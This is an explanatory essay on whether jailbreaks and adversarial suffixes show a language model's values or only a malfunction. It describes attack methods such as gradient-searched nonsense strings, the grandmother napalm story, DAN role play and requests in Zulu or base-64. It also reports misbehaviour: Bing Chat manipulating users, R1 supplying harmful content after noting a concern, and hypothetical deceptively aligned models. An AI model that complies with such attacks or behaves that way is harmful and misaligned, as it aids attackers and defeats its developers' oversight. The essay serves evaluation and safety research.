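# Are adversarial failures evidence about a model's values or malfunctions?

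## Adversarial failures and two ways to read them

An adversarial failure is unwanted behaviour that an AI model shows because someone searched for an input that produces it. Researchers have studied such failures for more than a decade, at first mostly in programs that label photographs and later in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of that work is computer security research on how easily an attacker can get a bad output and how a developer can prevent it. The failures also matter for alignment, which is whether a model acts on the goals its developers intended. If a model behaves well for everyone except a determined attacker, the attacker might have brought out bad aims the model already had, or might just have found a fault.

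Suppose an evaluator asks a chat model, in plain English, for instructions for making a chemical weapon. The model refuses, and refuses again when the evaluator repeats the request the next day and rewords it. The evaluator then adds twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) that a computer search has picked out. They look like gibberish to a human reader, a mix of word fragments, brackets and stray punctuation. The model now replies "Sure, here is" and gives the instructions. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, described the same pattern to alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. GPT-4 refuses to explain how to end all humans, but answers when someone adds a suffix of this sort or reframes the question in one of many other ways.

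One way to read the change is that the string revealed a disposition the model already had. On this reading, the model was willing to help with a weapon all along, and training had only taught it to decline requests that looked like the harmful ones in its training data. The other reading is that the string caused a malfunction by driving the computation into a state that ordinary text never produces. If so, the reply is no better a guide to the model's aims than a knee-jerk reflex is to a patient's wishes. Both readings are plausible. The reply is fluent and on topic, which would be odd for a malfunction, but it took a computer search to find the string, and no user would type it by accident.

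An evaluator deciding whether the model is aligned can err in both directions. If the willingness was real, the refusals are weak evidence of good conduct, and the model may do harm in some other unfamiliar situation without an attacker. An evaluator who treats the string as a software bug would miss that. If the string only broke something, an evaluator who treats it as proof of bad aims will have to condemn nearly every model, so the test won't separate good models from bad ones. According to Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, someone can almost always construct an input that makes a given trained neural network produce a chosen behaviour.

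Informed people disagree about which reading is right. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that safety training has failed to instil even a simple rule against helping with serious harm. On this account, the model has learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which give the right answer on familiar requests and fail elsewhere. That would be inner misalignment, in which a model learns a goal or rule that differs from the one its training rewarded. Another post, *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, classes such exploits as techniques for misuse rather than examples of misalignment in the model. A commenter objected that this view, if taken far enough, would mean that no misbehaviour ever counts as misalignment.

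The plain refusals cannot show which reading is right. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) gives two possible explanations of a successful jailbreak, both versions of the first reading. Training may have left the model with a brittle safety goal that another goal, such as following instructions, easily overrides. Or the model may be deceptively aligned, which here means that it behaves safely only when it believes it is being observed. Either kind of model would have refused every plain request from the evaluator, and so would a sound model with a fault in it.

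The AI industry tends to treat jailbreaks as flaws to fix. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is based on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. Such a grade helps a security team decide what to fix first, but none of its three measures concerns the AI model's aims. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise lists misuse and misalignment as separate risks to protect against. The running case is hard to classify because it could be either.

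### What a language model computes

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines input numbers with the weights over many layers to produce output numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores for labels such as "panda". To train the network, developers repeatedly run examples through it and slightly adjust the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.

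A language model is a neural network whose input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, of perhaps a hundred thousand, and whose output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary: how likely it is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reply, with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, is therefore a product:

p(reply | text) = p(t₁ | text) × p(t₂ | text, t₁) × …

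A model refuses a request when the tokens that begin a refusal are more probable than those that begin an answer. The model's output contains no separate yes or no to the request, and the answer normally keeps some probability, however small.

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, much of it from the internet. This gives the model wide knowledge but also, as Carlini and colleagues note, a tendency to reproduce the bias and abuse in that text. Developers then tune the model on tasks described with instructions and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the weights towards replies that human raters prefer. Refusal training is the part of this tuning that makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests.

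Training a model to refuse may barely change how it stores the information it withholds. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with probes, which are simple formulas that read information off a model's internal activity. Probes trained on models that had not yet learned to refuse could recover much of the information that jailbreaks extract from the tuned versions. In the running case, the chemistry was presumably in the model before the string arrived, since twenty tokens of gibberish contain no recipe. That does not favour either reading, because a person can know how to make a weapon and not want to tell anyone. Drawing a conclusion about the training from this stored knowledge takes a further argument, such as Millière's claim in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current methods only reinforce shallow behavioural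 dispositions.

### What the search does

The gradient lists how much the result of a calculation would change if each number that goes into it increased slightly. Developers train a model by using the gradient to adjust the weights while leaving the data alone. As Carlini explains in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. This search produces an optimised input, which is selected because it maximises some score of the model's output and which nobody wrote to mean anything. An adversarial example is an optimised input, often a slightly altered ordinary one, that makes a model give a wrong or unwanted output.

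The best-known example starts with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values by .007 on the network's scale, up or down, whichever raised the network's error. That amount corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees the same panda as before. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with high confidence (reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

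Systems with no aims, such as GoogLeNet, can fail this way, which is a serious point in favour of the malfunction reading. Goodfellow and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models in use. They trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on altered digits that people can still read. But their paper suggests that image classifiers fail because they never learned the concepts behind their labels and instead built a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up only on natural images. The forum post makes a similar complaint about jailbreaks, with a rule about weapons in place of the concept of a panda.

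The panda search only pushed the network away from the right answer; the gibbon was nobody's choice. With language models the attacker usually goes after a particular output. Ideally the search would look for any reply that contains weapon instructions, but nobody knows how to write that down as a formula, so attackers use the first words of a compliant reply as a stand-in. The search looks for the string that makes

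log p(opening | request, string)

as large as possible, where the request stays fixed and the opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here is". (The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum and makes no difference to which string wins.) The score rewards the opening and gives no credit for sense, and so the usual result is a nonsense string, an optimised sequence of tokens that has no meaning for a human reader.

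The attacker chose "Sure, here is" as the target before the search began, and the search tried strings until that phrase became probable. We therefore learn nothing new about the model in the running case from the fact that it opened with those words. The rest of the reply is harder to interpret because the attacker did not specify it. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that has begun a harmful reply will continue it without further pressure, so the instructions themselves come from the model's own way of continuing a text.

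Automated judges can also make a failure look worse than it was. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of them count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Such a judge would count a reply that begins "Sure, here is" and continues with platitudes, even though it contains nothing that would help someone build a weapon. An evaluator should read the whole output before asking what a failure means.

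### Nonsense strings, readable tricks and ordinary requests

A jailbreak is any input, readable or not, that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis, uses the word in much the same sense, for attacks ranging from elaborate role play to subtle subversion of the safety objective. The word is too broad for judging a model's values, so it helps to separate nonsense strings from readable tricks, and both from ordinary requests.

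An ordinary request involves no search or trick. If the model had given the instructions when the evaluator first asked, there would be little to interpret, since the answer would show how the model behaves. But harmful output from an ordinary request doesn't always expose a new weakness. Rando and colleagues mention the trivial case in which a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

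Readable tricks work at least partly through their meaning. A user might claim to be a safety researcher who needs examples of forbidden output, say that a late grandmother used to recite a recipe for napalm as a lullaby, or instruct the model to play DAN, a character who can "Do Anything Now". An evaluator can therefore ask how a decent person would respond to the same words. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argued that the grandmother story works by supplying a moral reason, so a model that falls for it is gullible but has in some sense adopted a moral system. The post has better examples for the opposite view, such as jailbreaks that only translate the request into Zulu or put it in the past tense. Those changes supply no reason to comply, so anyone who had understood the rule would still refuse.

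*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by underlying weakness, in categories that roughly match these cases. Some jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, as the grandmother story does. Others exploit mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, as the Zulu request does. Nonsense strings fit best under another of the paper's categories, lack of robustness, where the model saw too few training examples for its safeguards to withstand small adversarial changes.

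The question of values is hardest to answer when the adversarial input is a nonsense string. The string contains no story or argument, so an evaluator cannot ask what the model took to be true or which consideration won. The evaluator has only the change in the input and the change in the output to go on. The network may respond to patterns in the string that people do not see, so the string's apparent meaninglessness does not establish that it broke something.

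Real jailbreaks do not always fit one side. The same commenter observed that a carefully tuned readable jailbreak often loses much of its force when someone paraphrases it, which suggests that its effect depended partly on the exact wording. Gibberish strings sometimes contain a few loaded words. A readable attack that still works when paraphrased is a much better candidate for persuasion than one that does not.

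Models have become harder to break in all these ways, though progress is uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. Less than $300 was enough for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tests recombined known jailbreak techniques and did not test nonsense strings separately. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonsense strings work less well on larger models.

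A failed search for an adversarial string is weak evidence that none exists. Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which they knew a working input existed, and the best text attacks of 2023 still failed to find it. FAR.AI also describes safeguards other than refusal training. Developers filter prompts and replies, and they run monitors that check the model's reasoning before an answer appears. When a filter blocks the twenty tokens, users are safer, but the evaluator still does not know how the model would have replied.

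## Deciding what would count as a value

Whether the string exposed the model's values depends on what counts as a value in a machine. A strict definition could require beliefs, desires, intentions or self-awareness, which language models plausibly lack. Millière avoids that dispute by defining alignment through behaviour alone. A definition between these two works better for judging a jailbreak: a value is a stable tendency to bring about or avoid certain outcomes or acts, which guides competent behaviour across many situations. A model can have values in this sense without feeling anything, but a single output is not enough to establish one. If weapon instructions appear once, after one odd string, the evaluator still has to find out what tendency, if any, produced them.

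### Five explanations of the same reply

The two readings of the running case are too coarse to test. Between them they cover at least five claims, and each would call for a different verdict:

- The model has a hidden bad goal, and it refuses plain requests only because refusing serves that goal.
- The model learned a narrower rule than its developers intended, such as declining requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training data.
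- The model has no single set of values. It can produce many personas, or characters, and the string replaced the default assistant with another one.
- The model obeyed the attacker, as it would obey anyone who pressed it in the right way.
- The model's processing broke.

The most alarming possibility is that the model has a hidden goal, but the running case gives little support for this. A model with the goal of gaining influence, for example, would have no obvious reason to give a weapon recipe to a stranger who typed gibberish. If the model had a hidden goal, we would expect it to misbehave in ways nobody had asked for. Its answer might go beyond the request, or strings that different attackers found for different purposes might all elicit behaviour that serves the same goal. We would also expect the model to misbehave without any string when it had a good enough opportunity.

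If the model learned a narrow rule, other requests that look unlike its training examples should also get past the rule, including some that nobody had to search for, such as the requests in Zulu and in the past tense. The model should answer these requests competently, because the rest of it is working normally, and training on more varied requests should let fewer of them through.

If an attack changes the model's persona, the effects should extend beyond chemistry. The model might describe itself differently or give cruel advice on an unrelated matter, and it would probably stay in character for a while. If the model is instead obeying the attacker, it should provide whatever forbidden thing they ask for, pursue no aim of its own, and otherwise behave as usual.

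If the adversarial string caused a general breakdown, the model should also get worse at tasks unrelated to refusing, and its weapon instructions should contain mistakes. Fluent and correct chemistry is therefore evidence against a general breakdown, but not against a local one, just as a car whose brakes have failed can still steer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, points out that even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Losing to such an attack is not evidence that a system wanted to lose.

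More than one of the five claims can be true at once. A model may obey attackers because its rule against helping them is narrow, and a local fault may allow another persona to appear. The evaluator still has to say which claim is being tested, because their consequences are so different. A model with a hidden goal can't be trusted with any user, while an obedient model is dangerous when its user wants to do harm. Whether to call the obedient model misaligned depends on whose wishes count, because it did what its user wanted and what its developer had tried to prevent.

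### Competent failures and broken ones

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it cannot handle. It may behave erratically or in a way that serves an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano compared benign failures to holes in computer security, and thought they could be catastrophic where the stakes are high, as human incompetence can be. Unlike malign failures, though, they do not systematically work against human values.

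The running case looks benign by this definition, since the reply served an attacker. But the model also stayed competent, and its developers did not intend it to help make weapons, so the case also comes close to the definition of malign. The classification depends largely on the word "systematically". If ten attackers with different aims each get what they wanted, the failures have no common direction, and there is no sign that the model has a goal of its own. An evaluator who has seen only one jailbreak cannot tell whether the model's failures share a direction.

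Christiano conceded that the distinction is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system uses all its intelligence to pursue something the person does not want. The mistake is ordinary incompetence, but its effects systematically go against the person.

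Christiano also argued that only training makes a part of a model intelligent, so a part that does nothing on the training data cannot behave intelligently later. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that are also active on ordinary inputs. The reply in the running case meets that condition, since the model uses the same knowledge of chemistry and the same skill at following instructions when it helps a student with homework. But the reply of a model with no bad goal would meet it too, so a competent answer cannot by itself show that the failure was malign.

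In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed treating the distinction as two axes, capabilities and alignment. Robustness usually means a single quantity, how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. But in a new situation a system may lose its abilities and break, or it may keep them and competently pursue an objective other than the one that training rewarded. More robustness is therefore not always better, because people may be safer if a system with the wrong objective loses its abilities.

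In the running case, the model kept its chemistry knowledge and fluent prose when the string was added, but it stopped refusing. That looks like robust capabilities without robust alignment, but only if refusing is one of the model's aims. Recognising a harmful request within unusual text is also a skill, and if the string disrupted that skill, the failure was one of capability.

Commenters on *2-D Robustness* had much the same argument about adversarial pictures of pandas. One called the misread panda a pure capability failure, since an image classifier pursues no objective of its own. Another asked why it did not count as a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third replied with a cleaner example, a robot that plans its movements by search. In an unfamiliar setting, the search becomes too hard and the robot scores badly on the reward its programmers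 wrote down.

The third commenter admitted that behaviour alone never proves a system was incompetent rather than pursuing a different objective, because for any behaviour, one can invent an objective that it serves perfectly. But the commenter thought that giving up the distinction for that reason would go too far. People routinely use other information to tell incompetence from bad intent, and researchers can gather more of it by retraining the model or varying the prompt. The effort is worthwhile because capability failures should fade as models improve, while alignment failures may get worse.

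Mikulik knew of no obvious way to measure either axis. One proposal in the comments was to infer which objective the odd behaviour would best serve, train a new system until it serves that objective equally well, and count the training steps. A high count would mean that the behaviour took real competence. But for a jailbreak, the method would measure how hard it is to write the instructions the model gave, and would not show whose goal they served.

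In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau sorts attacks by what they exploit. Attacks on cognition exploit a model's particular circuitry. Any capable model has generally useful internal structures, which an attacker with enough freedom over the input can combine in pathological ways. Attacks on generalisation exploit kinds of situation for which training never settled what the model should do. Pfau's example is a user who asks how to build a bomb because someone has threatened to kill them if they don't. Ordinary training questions don't determine the right answer to that request.

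Pfau puts nonsense strings among the attacks on cognition, which suggests that the failure in the running case is a breakdown rather than a narrow rule. Pfau also expects more and better training data to steadily improve generalisation, with a less certain effect on cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering the input, on Pfau's account, should stop many cognition attacks but do little about the bomb threat. As a rough test, an evaluator could reword the prompt and see whether the failure goes away.

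But the test can mislead. Pfau classifies requests in base-64, a code that writes text using 64 characters, as attacks on cognition. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, however, lists such encodings alongside the Zulu requests as proof that models never learned the rule. Rewording either kind of request in plain English would restore the refusal, which is what we would expect from a model with a narrow rule, at least for the Zulu request.

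### The argument from a simple rule

That post, from February 2026, argues against a hope that its author calls alignment by default. On the hopeful view, human values are so pervasive in the training text that any capable learner will converge on them. The post treats jailbreaks as an empirical test of this, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The rule is simple. Few moral rules are plainer than the one against helping people do obvious and serious harm.
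2. The data are plentiful. Gratuitous cruelty makes up a tiny part of the internet, and developers reinforce the rule heavily in later training.
3. The training rewarded the right thing. No human rater marked a recipe for nerve gas as a good answer.
4. The incentive is strong. Companies have had years, excellent researchers and every commercial and legal reason to stop jailbreaks.
5. The model knows better. After reading the internet it can tell that such answers are wrong, and it apparently can even while jailbroken.
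6. Jailbreaks work anyway, and when developers patch one, users find another.

The author concludes that the models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, and that if alignment does not happen by default here, it is unlikely to happen by default for anything harder. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the wider claim that developers cannot reliably give a powerful AI any chosen goal, which Joe Carlsmith disputes.

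The rule is simple to state, but a chat model has to apply it alongside others. Developers also train models to be helpful, and a model that refuses too readily is unhelpful. The post handles this by considering only flagrant requests, where no sensible balance between the rule and helpfulness would favour answering. That restriction seems fair, and requests about chemical weapons fall within it.

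The incentive is harder to doubt now than it was a few years ago. The forum post that objects to calling prompt injections misalignment includes a guess that OpenAI did not much care whether a determined user could extract bomb instructions, so long as ordinary users never saw them. That guess is hard to defend after June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all its customers. According to the company's statement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

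The episode suggests that jailbreaks still turn up in the newest models. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 indicates that they have become harder to find, so the post's claim that new models are jailbroken within a couple of days is less true than it was. The author had anticipated this, arguing that if developers finally solved jailbreaks after years of patching, that would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

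The post's argument depends mostly on the premise that the model knows better. The author uses it to answer the objection that jailbreaks are failures of robustness and not evidence about goals. If a model recognises a rule and breaks it anyway, a malfunction would be an odd explanation. But the post's examples are readable tricks, and some jailbreaks use nonsense strings instead. We would have to examine a model's internal activity, not just its reply, to find out whether it still registers a request as harmful while such a string is acting on it.

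Several commenters accepted the facts but disputed the inference. One argued that an agent can be gullible and still have good values, comparing a jailbroken model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who wipes out an alien planet because he believes the battle is a simulation. Another replied that Ender was deceived, while jailbreaks generally don't work by making the model believe something false. This commenter argued that someone who agrees to commit a murder after being persuaded, fully aware that it is wrong, is simply unethical.

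The grandmother story does fit the comparison with Ender. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and hearing it again would do no further harm. Millière doubts that gullibility explains even this case. When asked, the models that fall for the story can readily say that a grandmother reciting napalm recipes at bedtime is unusual. They know enough about the world, so the failure must lie in how they weigh one consideration against another. The running case does not depend on who is right, because the string contains no story and Ender's excuse therefore does not apply.

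One commenter gave a different reply, arguing that the post was asking about the wrong thing. Alignment is a property of agents, which want things, and a language model is closer to a machine for simulating agents. On this view, asking whether the model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. When a user prompts the model to act as DAN, the helpful assistant keeps its good values but is no longer the one answering. The commenter thought that long runs of faked compliance and conversations that escalate over many turns work the same way, by letting the persona drift.

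The post's author largely accepted the framing and answered that users need the whole system to be safe. For alignment by default to hold, it would have to be easy both to train a persona with good values and to make that persona so dominant that realistic attacks cannot displace it. The author took jailbreaks as strong evidence that making the persona dominant enough is not easy. They took them as weaker evidence that training good values is not easy, since some jailbreaks work without changing the persona. This seems right, and it gives the evaluator in the running case a specific question, whether the assistant or some other character gave the instructions, which experiments on personas can help answer.

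The mildest reply to the post may also be the most useful. One commenter wrote that jailbreaks show alignment is imperfect, which is far from showing it is absent. A model that refuses every plain request for weapon instructions has learned something, and the remaining questions are in which contexts it fails, how badly, and for how long. This is consistent with the post, which argues against the claim that alignment is easy. An evaluator who concludes from the post that models have no good values at all goes beyond what its premises support.

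The mere existence of a bad input proves even less. One commenter cited a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that a suitable prompt can make any behaviour with a non-zero probability almost certain, then reread the paper and withdrew the claim. Another pointed out that even well-designed security systems have an "adversarial" input, the correct password. The important question is how much effort an attacker needs to find such an input.

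### Jailbreaks as a form of control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom the February 2026 post names among the optimists, draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same events. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, they reject the argument that jailbreaks show AI is hard to control, "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". In Pope's example, a developer trains a model never to insult anyone, and some users write prompts to get insults from it. The model generally follows whichever technique someone applied last, so somebody is always in control of it. Pope compares the contest to table tennis, where a spectator who sees the ball keep changing direction should not conclude that balls have an inner tendency to turn round.

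*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) responded to the essay, and Sam Marks objected to the essay's point about jailbreaks in a comment on that response. Marks argued that the developer had failed at alignment, even if the attacker had succeeded. The developer wanted a model that would never say racist things whatever anyone typed, and slight pressure from a user was enough to make it say them. Marks suspected that part of the cause was a drive, left over from the first stage of training, to continue a text the way the web would. Another commenter defended the essay on the ground that a human, not the AI, has to carry out the jailbreak.

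Belrose and Pope have a good case against a hidden goal, since a model that follows whichever prompt came last shows no sign of pursuing a goal of its own. But their account also makes it harder to credit the model with a value against causing harm, because a value has to hold steady across many situations, and the model's refusals don't express one if they give way to the next skilful prompt. On that point, the optimists and the February 2026 post agree more than they seem to. Belrose's optimism doesn't depend on the refusals expressing a value, however. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Belrose wrote that the arguments hold as long as developers can adjust a network's weights directly, which nobody can do with a human brain.

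The post about prompt injections defends a similar position with everyday comparisons. Nobody expects a kitchen knife to refuse when its owner wants to use it in a way the manufacturer would dislike. People don't meet that standard either, since con artists and salespeople regularly get them to act against their values, and the author would still call a grandmother aligned if a swindler had fooled her. On this view, a model is misaligned when it pursues something that no human operator intended. A jailbreak is closer to a crude attempt at alignment, in which a user steers a capable but unwilling model towards what the user wants.

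A better test than the knife, suggested in the replies to that post, is how much it takes to produce the behaviour. One commenter observed that we would not call a grandmother dangerous if someone had to drug her before she turned violent, but we do call a man violent if mild insults set him off. Others brought up Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had aggressively contradicted and manipulated users who had not set out to provoke it. Neither Microsoft nor the users wanted that behaviour, so it came closer to an alignment failure than anything a user had to engineer. By both standards the running case looks mild, because the evaluator wanted the instructions and needed a computer search to get them.

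Still, the comparison with a knife obscures how hard it can be to say who the user is. If a thief could unlock a stolen phone by showing it a specially made picture, the phone would be doing what the thief wanted, but its owner would rightly call it defective.

### Dispositions without deliberation

Millière traces a model's tendency to follow whichever push came last to what its training leaves out. Developers try to train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms conflict. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask the same question, and an answer that helps the student could also help the poisoner harm someone. People face such conflicts too, but they can stop and deliberate. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone must break a promise to prevent a serious accident. Both duties are real, and the person weighs them to work out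 what to do all things considered.

Current training gives models no such procedure, according to Millière. It strengthens a disposition to help and a disposition to refuse, and when a prompt triggers both, which one is stronger depends on the wording. Many effective jailbreaks exploit this by making the downside of refusing vivid. For example, a student may plead for help with debate practice and ask for one-sided arguments in favour of something vile. The story is plausible, and the two dispositions would conflict even if it were true.

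Millière calls the resulting alignment shallow in two respects. Tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a little further training on harmful examples can bring the old behaviour back. Tuning also generalises only locally, so a model that has learned to refuse requests about bombs will refuse requests about missiles but may still give way to a cleverly framed conflict. This account adds a mechanism to the narrow-rule explanation. It also allows for obedience as an explanation, because helpfulness is one of the competing dispositions.

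As expected, models that write out their reasoning before answering are somewhat better at resisting attacks. In one benchmark, OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, though 28% of attacks using the most effective techniques still succeeded. Millière found that DeepSeek's R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. Such a model can state the relevant consideration without being much influenced by it. These figures are out of date, since they come from the reasoning models of early 2025 and their successors are harder to break. But it still makes sense to require that a model's conclusion about what it should do determine what it does.

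Millière's account has two limits in the running case. First, deliberation is a lot to ask of a value. Most honest people return a lost wallet without weighing any norms, and we don't think they are less honest for it. A stable habit can be a value, and deliberation matters mainly because it keeps people's behavior consistent in situations their habits don't cover. Second, as Millière acknowledges, some attacks, such as meaningless token sequences, do not exploit a conflict of norms. Millière sets these aside as easy to catch with a separate classifier, and so does not explain what they do to a model.

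### Inputs that alter what they test

Philosophers have studied a problem of the same form. Calling a glass fragile seems to mean that it would break if struck. C. B. Martin published a famous challenge to this analysis in 1994, which Alan Hájek retells in *Minkish dispositions*. A dead wire is attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and immediately makes the wire live. Anyone who touches the wire with a conductor will get a current, even though the wire is dead while nothing is touching it.

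*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* discusses David Lewis's version, which involves a sorcerer and a glass. The sorcerer might protect a fragile glass whenever something is about to hit it, so that it would not break even though it is fragile. The sorcerer might also weaken a sturdy glass just as the blow arrives, so that it would break even though it was not fragile.

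The model in the running case could be like either glass. If the string caused a malfunction, the model was like the sturdy glass, and the string weakened it. If the string revealed a disposition, the model was like the fragile glass all along. Refusal training protected it, as the sorcerer protected the glass, and the string removed that protection. On either account, the model would give the instructions if someone added the string, so we can't use that fact to tell which account is right.

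Philosophers disagree about whether the protector can be part of the object. In a chat model it would have to be, because refusal training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. This makes it harder to call the willing model underneath the "real" one. If built-in protection is part of what a thing is, a model that refuses reliably is sturdy to that extent, whatever it would have done before the training.

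One weakness of the comparison is that a string doesn't change the model's weights. Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions come and go and that we can cause them to. Glass-blowers anneal a joint to make it less fragile, and annoyances can make a man irascible. In a chat model, whatever the string changes must last only as long as the string remains in the text. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everyday words such as "fragile" don't specify which stimuli count. A tumbler that shatters only in a hydraulic press is not fragile in any useful sense. "Harmless" is vague in the same way. So even if the string is just another stimulus, and a model that answers it is disposed to answer, an evaluator who calls a model harmless still has to say which inputs the word covers.

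Some attacks clearly resemble the electro-fink. An attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples or overwrites its internal activity has altered it before testing it. A case raised in the discussion of the February 2026 post is nearly as clear. After a long run of the letter "a", GPT-4 reportedly stopped behaving like an assistant and began continuing arbitrary text, including things it would otherwise have declined to write.

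Requests in Zulu or in the past tense are at the other extreme. The model understands them, real users write that way, and nothing has altered the model before it reads them. A model that answers them was already fragile, like a glass that breaks when struck. The grandmother story is different again, because it gives the model false information without changing its dispositions.

A nonsense string resembles the electro-fink if it puts the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, and that state produces the answer. If the string works through patterns that the model also responds to in everyday text, it is closer to a plain blow. In that case, milder, readable inputs that contain the same patterns should push the model in the same direction.

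## Estimating how much of the behaviour the search produced

The evaluator in the running case found a string that works. How much the evaluator can learn about the model from this depends on how likely the same search was to succeed against a model with nothing wrong with its aims. If the search nearly always succeeds against such a model, another success is almost no evidence about this model's aims, however bad the output looks.

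Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Let "bad" mean that the model has a harmful disposition, such as a hidden goal or a standing willingness to help with weapons, and let "sound" mean that it has none. Then

odds of bad after a success = odds of bad before × p(success | bad) / p(success | sound)

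The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the evaluator starts 10% confident that the model is bad, which is odds of 1 to 9. An unlimited search may use any string and run for any length of time. A short search may try only prompts that a real user might type.

| Search | p(success \| bad) | p(success \| sound) | Probability of bad after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
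| Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.97 | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| Short, realistic prompts | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57% | 4.5% |

A success from the unlimited search has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so it barely changes the evaluator's estimate. Even ten independent successes of this kind would raise the probability of the bad disposition only to about 12%, which is why a long list of machine-found jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks. A success from the short search has a ratio of 12, so a single one makes the bad disposition more likely than not, even though the harmful reply could be word for word the same in both cases.

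A success against one of the hardened models of 2026 isn't automatically better evidence either. If new safeguards cut the unlimited search's chances of breaking a bad model and a sound one to a hundredth of what they were, the ratio is still 1.02. A success becomes more informative only if the safeguards reduce the chance of breaking a sound model by a larger factor than the chance of breaking a bad one.

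### What a prompt can make a model say

Most of this depends on the 0.97, which nobody can measure directly because there is no model that everyone agrees is sound. The closest substitute is experiments in which researchers made models produce text that no model would have a reason to prefer.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much output an attacker can dictate by changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers into which it converts its tokens. This normally takes white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity. Fort chose a random context and a random target sequence of tokens, then used the gradient to adjust the activations at the start of the context until the model's most likely continuation was exactly the target. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, controlling one token's activations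 was enough to dictate about 119 or 128 tokens of output half the time, depending on which experiments go into the estimate. In a model with 70 million weights, the figure was 24. The length of the dictated text grew in proportion to the number of token positions controlled.

Reciting a hundred random tokens does not show that a model wants to recite them. An attacker with this much control could make a sound model produce almost any short output, so an estimate of 0.97 seems about right. The attack is also fairly realistic. Fort points out that some chatbots insert images into the model as activations, which may give an optimised image far more control over the model than an optimised sentence.

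Text gives an attacker much less control. Fort had to replace about eight input tokens in the 70-million-weight model to force one chosen output token, and about 33 to force four. At that rate, the evaluator's twenty tokens would force two or three random output tokens. Fort's search fixed one position at a time and never revisited earlier ones, so a better search might need fewer input tokens.

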